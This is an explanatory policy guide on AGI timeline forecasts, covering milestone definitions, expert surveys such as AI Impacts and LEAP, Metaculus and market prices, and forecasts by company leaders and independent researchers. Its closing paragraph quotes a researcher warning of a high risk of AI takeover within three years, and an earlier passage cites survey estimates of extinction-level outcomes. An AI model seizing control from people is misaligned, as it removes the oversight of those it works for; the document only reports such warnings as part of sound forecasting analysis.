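# AGI timelines and policy under deep uncertainty: how to read the forecasts, test the claim of AGI by 2030, and decide what to do

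## What an AGI timeline is and what it is needed for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do, rather than one narrow job such as playing chess or reading scans. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system will arrive. A timeline is most useful as a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over many years, but many forecasters publish only a single date. Survey researchers, forecasting platforms, company leaders and independent modellers all produce timelines, and these differ by decades, with some forecasting AGI in the next few years and others after 2050.

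AGI timelines matter to governments because much of what they might do in response takes years to set up. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that if roughly human-level systems could plausibly emerge within two decades, investment, institutional reform and international strategy have to allow for it. If such systems came much later, or never, the right response would be different.

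A date alone does not tell an official what to do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two people who accept the same forecast may reach different conclusions, because they face different constraints and weigh security against innovation differently. Officials also often need a different number from the headline date. If an inspection body takes five years to build, the official planning it needs to know the chance that AGI arrives within about five years, which a forecast of "around 2040" does not give.

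### What counts as AGI

Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. AGI has that meaning below unless a forecaster defined it differently, which happens often. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition, the ability to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which resembles the wording in OpenAI's charter. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* about two stricter milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL).

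The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes the panel's definition, which is the most exact of the definitions here. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks two more milestones: the automated coder, and an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The idea of transformative AI goes back to a 2016 essay by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky.

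| Milestone | What has to be true | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | AI performs most such work at or above human level, across many fields | Nobody has fixed which work counts or how much is "most" |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | "Every task" takes in physical work |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For every occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers | Nobody has to have adopted the machines |
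| LEAP's 90th-percentile professional | AI on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | It may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour |
| Automated coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding only |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The comparison is with the best people, well above the typical worker |
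| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | The test is the effect on the world, whatever the system can do |

These milestones have no simple order from easy to hard. LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, because the AI need not be able to wire a house and could cost several times what a person costs. But it also requires that a company be selling the AI, whereas HLMI requires only that machines could do the work.

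Authors also use the labels differently. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than every task. Sarma and colleagues use both meanings in different places. They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, while Grace and colleagues told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may still have read deployment into the question, which is one possible reason the survey's FAOL dates are so much later than its HLMI dates. An adviser who wants to quote a date should check which question the forecasters answered.

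The definition of AGI matters more as the forecast dates get closer. According to a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. The post defines three milestones by how a sector's output would change if every human were removed. "Adequacy" is the first point at which machines alone could keep any output going. "Parity" comes when losing the machines would slow the sector more than losing the people would. "Supremacy" comes when output would rise if the people left, as is already true of chess.

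For AI research, the author expects adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. Someone with this view could honestly answer either "about two years" or "about five" when asked how soon AI will automate AI research. On this scale, the automated coder is roughly at parity, but only in coding, and a company that had one might still find its engineers useful.

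For some policies, none of the seven milestones is the right target. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general intelligence might pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. Safeguards against AI-assisted attacks may come too late if policymakers wait for AGI, however defined, before introducing them.

### Capability, deployment and social change

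Even with a definition fixed, "when will AGI arrive?" has at least three answers. Sarma and colleagues separate them as stages:

1. The capability exists. Some system can do the work for the first time, probably inside the company that built it. Outsiders may not know, and even the company may find it hard to establish in controlled tests.
2. The capability is in use. Firms and public bodies have built it into widely used products or workflows, but the broad effects have not yet shown up.
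3. Society changes measurably. The effects appear at scale in productivity, employment, national security or the balance between states.

HLMI and FAOL belong to the first stage, and transformative AI belongs to the third. LEAP's definition falls between the first and second because it requires a product on the market but no minimum number of users.

Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right. A fifteen-year gap would not be unusual. According to the economic histories that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, and that lag covers only the step from the second stage to the third.

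There are reasons to expect AI to move faster. Companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. ChatGPT also reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but I put limited weight on this. It shows people trying a chatbot, which is evidence about the second stage and only weak evidence of how long firms take to reorganise their work.

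The two claims conflict only if the economist also thinks the capability itself will not exist until the 2040s, and an adviser can find that out by asking.

Which stage matters depends on the policy. Security measures have to be timed to the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone deploys it widely. Labour and education policy can be timed to the third, which leaves more time to watch and adjust. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 wargames in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

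### How to read a forecast

The median of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The other 50% covers AGI arriving later or never. The 25% date is the earlier date by which the forecaster thinks the chance is one in four. For preparations that take a long time, the 25% date is often more useful than the median.

The median also differs from the mode, the single most likely year. A forecaster may think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 well below half, because the remaining probability is spread over decades. Newspapers confused the two when covering *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that several newspapers treated the scenario as a confident prediction for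 2027, then compared that modal year with later figures of a different kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, did move to later dates, but his median went from 2028 at publication to December 2030 as of January 2026.

Many forecasts are conditional: they hold only if something else is true. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the overall chance for a given year, multiply the two:

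chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If we draw a straight line between the published points, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the result. These figures are approximate because the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median answer to each question separately, and there may be no expert who holds that exact combination of views.

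Other conditions are easier to miss because no number comes with them. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. An official who quotes those dates as an unconditional prediction is assuming that their own government won't intervene.

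"AGI will probably arrive by 2030" puts the chance above one half. "AGI could arrive by 2030" is a weaker claim, true at 45% and arguably at 3%, so it needs a number to be useful. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On those figures, it was fair to say HLMI "could arrive by 2027" but badly wrong to say it "will probably arrive by 2027". Readers also need to check which milestone a forecast covers. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, which justifies "probably" for automated coding, but it isn't a forecast of AGI.

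A forecast that AGI could arrive by a given date may still justify preparation. Defence planners write plans for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts the same way.

### Deep uncertainty and evidence-based foresight

An insurer covering a hundred thousand houses faces ordinary risk, because it can estimate from past records roughly how many will burn, even though it does not know which ones. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and all three apply to AGI. Researchers dispute whether current methods can produce AGI, they give very different probabilities of it arriving by the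 same date, and people disagree about how much risk to accept for faster growth.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) goes further and holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. That seems too strong for AGI. Forecasters have changed their dates in response to new measurements of what AI can do, and their probabilities are still useful as a record of informed opinion. But the data do not yet provide one probability distribution that all the parties would accept.

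Evidence-based foresight lets officials work under those conditions by preparing for several futures, tying each to stated evidence and revising them as the evidence changes, instead of relying on one date. Foresight succeeds if it leads to a better plan, even when none of the imagined futures comes about in full, whereas a prediction has to match what happens. The method in RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* therefore starts with the plan and is used to identify what distinguishes the futures in which it works from those in which it fails.

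The British scenarios are a good official example. They follow three paths for AI capability to 2030:

- Progress slows, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks.
- Progress continues on current trends, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks.
- Progress accelerates sharply, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

The middle path comes close to AGI as defined above, so a department that plans only for "current trends" is already planning for something like AGI by 2030. The Government Office for Science doesn't say how likely any of these paths is. Climate researchers have argued for years over whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Some think it can't be done honestly, and others reply that readers will then supply worse probabilities of their own. The second group has a point, which is a reason to keep forecasts and scenarios side by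 side.

### The two errors

A government can prepare too little for a real threat, which is underreaction, or impose costly restrictions that the threat did not justify, which is overcorrection. (Decision analysts measure either mistake by its regret, the extra cost compared with the best action for the future that occurred.)

The European Union may have underreacted to AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a budget conference in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (quoted by Negele and colleagues). The budget runs for seven years, so such an assumption can affect spending long after the evidence has changed. Whether it did damage depends on how AI develops, and "approach human reasoning" is too vague a milestone to check. Von der Leyen added that the Commission now expected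 it "already next year", but a government that based policy on that date alone would risk overreacting.

Suppose, as an example of overcorrection, that a legislature becomes convinced AGI will arrive in 2028. It forbids anyone to train a model above a fixed amount of computing power without a licence, and sets no date for reviewing the rule. AGI turns out to be decades away. Hospitals and small firms have meanwhile gone without useful systems, and the rule may not have covered the dangerous ones, since, as Sarma and colleagues observe, the amount of computing power does not uniquely determine what a model can do. The same law might have been defensible if it had been meant to stop a specific danger that existed well before AGI, such as help with biological weapons, and the legislature had had evidence of that danger.

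## Reading surveys of experts

When a briefing says "AI experts" expect AGI by a certain year, that year usually comes from a survey. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The LEAP panel has more recent answers. In both cases, the headline date depends heavily on how the organisers worded the question and combined the answers.

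### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts selects experts by where they have published, not by reputation. In 2023 it wrote to every author from six leading publication venues whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered, according to its *FAQ* on methods. Respondents received $50 each. Earlier rounds covered only two venues, the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply.

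Each respondent sees only part of the survey, because the organisers put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. This leaves room for more questions and lets the organisers compare different wordings of the same one. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so critics have been wrong to take the small number of answers to some questions as a sign that people skipped them.

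Surveys ask about timing in two forms. In the fixed-probability form, respondents see a probability, such as 50%, and give the number of years until the milestone is that likely. In the fixed-year form, they see a number of years, such as twenty, and give the probability that the milestone will arrive by then. Each respondent gets the same form throughout and gives three year-probability pairs for a milestone. Answers shift with the form of the question, although someone with a settled view would describe the same curve either way. Sarma and colleagues put this framing effect at ten to fifteen years, with the milestone's definition held constant.

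Analysts then have to turn thousands of these triplets into one curve. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) divides the work into two steps and notes that both require judgement.

The first step is to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points. For HLMI in 2023, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each of 1,714 respondents' answers. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so its curve usually can't pass exactly through all three points and only approximates what the person said. The curve also eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent a belief that HLMI may never arrive.

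The second step is to combine the curves, usually by averaging them. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast has a median of 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. Using the middle answer instead of the average would give a 40% chance by 2040 and a later median. Both methods are reasonable, but it would be false to describe the averaged curve as showing that "half of experts expect HLMI by 2040".

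### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

The 2023 results did not appear in a journal until October 2025. They are best read as a record of what researchers thought in the first year after ChatGPT.

| Survey round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

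The predicted date for HLMI hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier over the following year. The most likely cause is ChatGPT's release between the last two rounds. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, interprets the change as a sign that the new language models surprised researchers as much as everyone else. The organisers also invited researchers from six venues in the last round, up from two in the round before, which may account for some of the change.

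The FAOL date has been much less stable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, put it 122 years away. The estimated date then moved 26 years further into the future and, a year after that, 48 years closer. These estimates are reasonable evidence that researchers associate full automation with the distant future, but very weak evidence for any particular year.

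The gap between the two milestones is harder to explain. The combined forecasts put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, but under the definitions a consistent forecaster has to put FAOL no later than HLMI. A job is made up of tasks, so if unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job.

The organisers randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so the two groups should have held much the same views on average. A difference this large almost certainly comes from the questions. Individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves, since each answered only one.

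Some respondents may have read "full automation" as a claim about adoption, as discussed above. 80,000 Hours suggests they might have pictured a world in which machines are better at everything but people still work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or that they did not think hard about the question. The wording may also have mattered, if "every task" brings typical tasks to mind while "every occupation" prompts people to look for exceptions. Nobody has established which explanation is right, and they could all be partly true.

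The same survey contains another apparent inconsistency. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s, yet the median respondent asked about the job of an AI researcher gave only a 5% chance that AI could do it by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is an average, which respondents with very early dates can pull up, while the second is a median. Even so, machines that could do everything could also do AI research, so it is hard to believe both forecasts.

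The usual headline figure leaves out the FAOL answers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that this biases the result, because the omitted answers are so much later. An adviser who quotes 2047 for HLMI should also give 2116 for FAOL, with a sentence on why the two differ. A minister who hears only one of these dates could greatly overestimate how much researchers agree and how precise their forecasts are.

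### The December 2024 round

The organisers repeated the survey in December 2024 with nearly the same questions and published the results in September 2026. The respondents were 1,580 researchers who, as before, had published at leading venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It also calls the survey the largest of its kind at the time, although the 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents.

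One of its forecasts already looks far too late. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and Todd says it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Solving mathematical problems is much narrower than doing all the tasks in an economy, so even a bad miss on this forecast wouldn't show how far off the HLMI date is, but it does make that date hard to treat as a cautious lower limit.

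The new round also means that 2047 is no longer the latest HLMI forecast in the series. Sarma and colleagues could fairly treat it as current at the start of 2026, but a briefing written now should present it as a 2023 figure.

### LEAP's dates for AGI

LEAP asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in its eighth wave. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. As worked out earlier, accounting for that figure gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the overall median falls after 2050.

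The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047, which implies a probability of about 40% by that year. The 2023 HLMI median is also 2047, but the two figures do not corroborate each other because they concern different milestones and rest on different assumptions. The superforecasters' median assumes that AGI arrives this century, while the HLMI median assumes only that science continues without major disruption.

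Multiplying medians is a shortcut, and it can go badly wrong. Take an invented panel of three:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | If so, chance by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Panel median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the middle panellist's overall chance is 24%. The figures differ because each column's median comes from a different panellist. With other numbers, multiplying the medians can give a result that is too low instead.

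The error is probably smaller in the real panel, because the people who are surest that AGI will arrive this century probably also tend to expect it sooner. If the panellists ranked in the same order on both questions, the same person would be in the middle on each and the shortcut would be exact. So 40% by 2050 is a fair working figure, though the Forecasting Research Institute could calculate the exact one by multiplying each panellist's own answers before taking the median.

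The question also tests for AGI in an unusual way, by asking panellists to forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. The remaining 20% therefore covers three outcomes: AGI never arrives, it arrives after 2100, or it arrives by 2100 without a majority of the panel agreeing that it has. The third would matter much more than the others to an official deciding how to spend money in the 2030s.

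One clear advantage of LEAP over the AI Impacts series is that many of the same people answer repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the ratings that 264 panellists gave AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in this wave. The ratings used a ten-level scale on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these modest rises reflect changes in their views, not in who was answering.

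### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios for 2030

A question in LEAP's first wave led to a public argument and a correction. Panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute initially announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

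Some critics thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI could do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load the dishwasher in some homes. The question had no slower option, so a panellist who expected less progress had to choose "slow". The label might also have suggested that no sensible person would predict less.

One of the institute's researchers replied that panellists had to say which scenario matched reality best, so "slow" also covered slower outcomes. The researcher added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This answers the complaint that sceptics had no option to choose, but it doesn't show that the labels had no influence on the answers. To test that, the institute would have to give some panellists a version with a slower bottom scenario and compare the results.

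The more damaging objection was that nobody had given a probability. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which is a forecast of vote share. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panellist expects 80% of colleagues to recognise it. If it doesn't, 17% will still choose "rapid", because people disagree about what they are seeing. The expected vote share is:

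0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.17 = 0.233

This panellist would answer 23%, and the original announcement would have reported a 10% chance of rapid progress as 23%. The two numbers match only in special cases, such as when the whole panel is sure to agree in 2030.

The institute accepted the point and by early December 2025 had rewritten the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Older briefings that give "a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030" are therefore incorrect. The AGI question in wave 8 also depends on the panel's later opinion, but its 80% is a probability because panellists estimated how likely it was that a majority would agree.

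### Whether researchers think scaling is enough

Some surveys cover how AGI might come about rather than when. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

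This result doesn't support the claim that AGI is far away, though people often cite it as evidence for that. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of current systems will be enough and still expect someone to find the missing ideas within five years. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. AI companies were already combining larger models with newer training methods, and respondents may have disagreed about whether those methods counted as current.

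The AAAI figure is more useful for examining other forecasts. A model that predicts AGI by extending existing trends in computing power relies on an assumption that most of these respondents rejected. They answered before the advances of 2026, and some may have changed their minds since.

### Checks to make before using a survey

The first thing to check in a survey is how it defines AGI, including how much of human work the definition covers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed conference attendees in 2018 and found a median of 25 years until a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid for. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years. A survey that asks about "most" work and one that asks about "all" of it can therefore give dates decades apart even if their respondents agree.

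It also helps to check how the question was framed and whether the organisers tried more than one version of it. The AI Impacts results look less consistent than those of many surveys partly because the organisers tested for inconsistency. A survey that uses a single wording may be just as sensitive to framing, but readers can't tell how sensitive it is.

The most extreme known example concerns the risk of human extinction. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that the lower answers are not necessarily more reliable. Answers about AGI dates are unlikely to vary as much, since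 they don't involve such tiny probabilities, but the example is a good reason to ask for the exact wording.

A low response rate is a reason for caution, but it biases a survey's results only if the people who did not answer think differently from those who did. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. Another large survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. In one analysis of 199 surveys on all subjects, the median was 26%, and surveys with very long invitation lists had lower rates.

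Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, showed how much this could matter in a comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% probability on extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If people this worried were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. The same arithmetic would apply to people who expect AGI early.

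The available evidence suggests a smaller bias. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had hardly thought about it gave the same median risk as the whole group. For dates, the clearest sign of bias is in the other direction. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. A representative survey might therefore have produced a somewhat earlier date.

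Selection bias can begin with the choice of whom to invite. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three conferences and found that the conference they attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. Those at the meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to go to a conference about it. Inviting everyone who published at the main venues avoids much of this problem, but 80,000 Hours points out that someone can publish excellent papers on one type of algorithm without being any good at forecasting the whole field. Superforecasters have a strong record on short-term questions but often know little about AI.

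Finally, the date of the fieldwork matters, and it may be much earlier than the date on the cover. The AI Impacts results published in September 2026 record opinions from December 2024. Even a fast survey can become outdated before it closes. While LEAP's eighth wave was still open, the evaluation organisation METR reported that a new Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. When the wave opened, less than three weeks earlier, the best figure had been an hour and a half, and the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were only three to three and a half hours.

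## Reading forecasting platforms, company leaders and individual forecasters

Some forecasts are updated more often than surveys. A forecasting website can show a new median within a day, company leaders revise their dates in interviews, and some independent forecasters publish updates every few months. But these forecasters mostly volunteered their predictions, and some profit if others believe them.

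### How Metaculus produces a date

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. For a question about timing, each user draws a probability curve over future dates. The site averages everyone's latest curve, giving more weight to recent ones. The published median can therefore move when new people submit forecasts, even if nobody has changed their mind. The site's combined forecasts have a good record on near-term politics and economics, but 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer its AGI question are unusually interested in AI.

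That question is Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. To settle it, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to catch it out using text, images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- score well on exam questions across many academic fields
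- solve interview-level programming problems, nearly all of them at the first attempt

80,000 Hours considers this test too strict in one way and too lax in another. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most office work and still fail on the model car. But a system could also pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because it couldn't work independently for weeks or come up with a new scientific idea.

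The median has moved a long way, in both directions. The figures for February and March 2026 come from copies of the question that Longterm Wiki saved.

| When | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | not available |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | not available |
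| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | not available |
| Mid to late 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Between early 2025 and late 2026, the median date for AGI moved seven months later, but because more time than that had passed, it went from about five years away to about four. A journalist could truthfully report either that the predicted date had slipped or that it was closer. Small movements mean very little. During October 2025 alone, the median moved four months earlier, from October 2033 to June 2033.

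Metaculus also has an easier question, on "weakly general" AI, which Anthony (2020) opened in January 2020. Its tests include school-level maths and an old video game. The median forecast only moved from August 2027 in October 2025 to September 2027 about a year later, while the date for the harder question came forward by over two years. Part of the remaining wait may be for somebody to run the tests and announce the result, rather than for AI to become more capable.

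On a third question, users expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the site's median for general AI. That makes no sense, since superintelligence should not come before general AI. Adding medians can mislead just as multiplying them can, and only 357 people answered the third question, against about 1,900 for general AI. An adviser should not build a timetable by adding medians from different questions.

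### Why market prices are weak evidence about distant dates

Metaculus users compete for points, while traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. People often read a contract's price as the probability of the event, but this reading is much less reliable for events many years away, because traders have to tie up their money until the outcome is known.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2040. It costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%. The expected profit is 20%, but over fourteen years that is only about 1.3% a year. If government bonds pay 4%, the same 50 cents would grow to about 87 cents, compared with an expected 60 cents from the contract. The trader would buy only if the price fell to

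0.60 / 1.04¹⁴ ≈ 0.35

or 35 cents. Someone who thinks the price is too high faces a similar problem, so a wrong price can last for years. Markets can reduce this by paying interest on the money traders have committed. With AGI, traders may also doubt that their winnings would be worth much in a world it had transformed.

Many AGI markets also have very few traders. The play-money site Manifold copied Metaculus's question for a market of its own, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which had 23 traders and an expected date of 2036. This date isn't directly comparable with the Metaculus median because it is an average, and a small chance of AGI in the 2090s pulls it later.

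Platforms also tend to choose milestones that are easier than AGI, because strangers have to be able to agree on the answer from public evidence, and an exam score is much easier to check than a year of competent office work. AI companies also train their systems on problems like those in the exams. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, only seven traders took part, and they put a 76% chance on the system that meets Metaculus's criteria not deserving the name AGI. But the robotics condition makes the milestone harder, so it is hard to say whether the Metaculus date is too early or too late for AGI as defined here.

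### What company leaders say, and what they gain by saying it

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, brought his AGI forecast forward twice in 2026. In April he thought AGI was very likely to arrive within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives all three forecasts. Hunt's *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (2026) quotes him from the October interview as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

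The change is smaller than it sounds, because the middle of the forecast moved earlier by only a little over a year. Two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029. Three to five years from June, with a year's margin on each side, is mid-2028 to mid-2032, which already includes the whole new range. Hassabis gave no probability in October, and he sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has also proposed an "Einstein test" of whether an AI that knows only the physics of the early 1910s could come up with general relativity.

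Other leaders have named different milestones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, TechCrunch reported. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes the company for not making clear how probable it thinks this is, and predicts that the forecast will be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027.

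Company leaders know things that outsiders don't, because they see models months before release and know how much of their own research AI already does. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's internal measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's model research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, but cautions that such figures come from the company itself.

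Company leaders also have a lot to gain from forecasting an early date, which helps them raise money, recruit staff and get meetings with ministers. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. In the October interview, he warned against hasty legislation, arguing that the wrong regulation is worse than none. An official can take his date seriously without accepting his advice on legislation.

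These forecasts are probably not all advertising. Over 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to build the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis have all said they want the world to be able to coordinate a pause. People who were only promoting a product would be unlikely to ask for ways to slow it down. This is evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong. People who expected AGI soon were always more likely to join these companies.

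Company leaders have a mixed recent record. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic over the past eighteen months, but AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes missed predictions by Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A leader's date is probably best treated as the early end of a range. An official who meets one of these leaders will learn more by asking what measurements led to the date than by asking for the date again.

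### Outsiders with short and long timelines

Forecasters outside the companies can disagree less than their medians suggest. The AI researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. When they debated each other in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. These probabilities are much closer than the medians, which are more than a decade apart partly because they concern different milestones. Both men thought the probabilities were high enough that society needs a serious plan.

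Sceptics' predictions can also be compatible with short timelines. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the claims made for language models, predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Even if he is right, Hassabis could still be right about 2029.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in March 2026, in a passage that Wiblin quotes, that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends". This means that the data allow such timelines, but it doesn't give a probability for them. In November Christiano went further and told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported.

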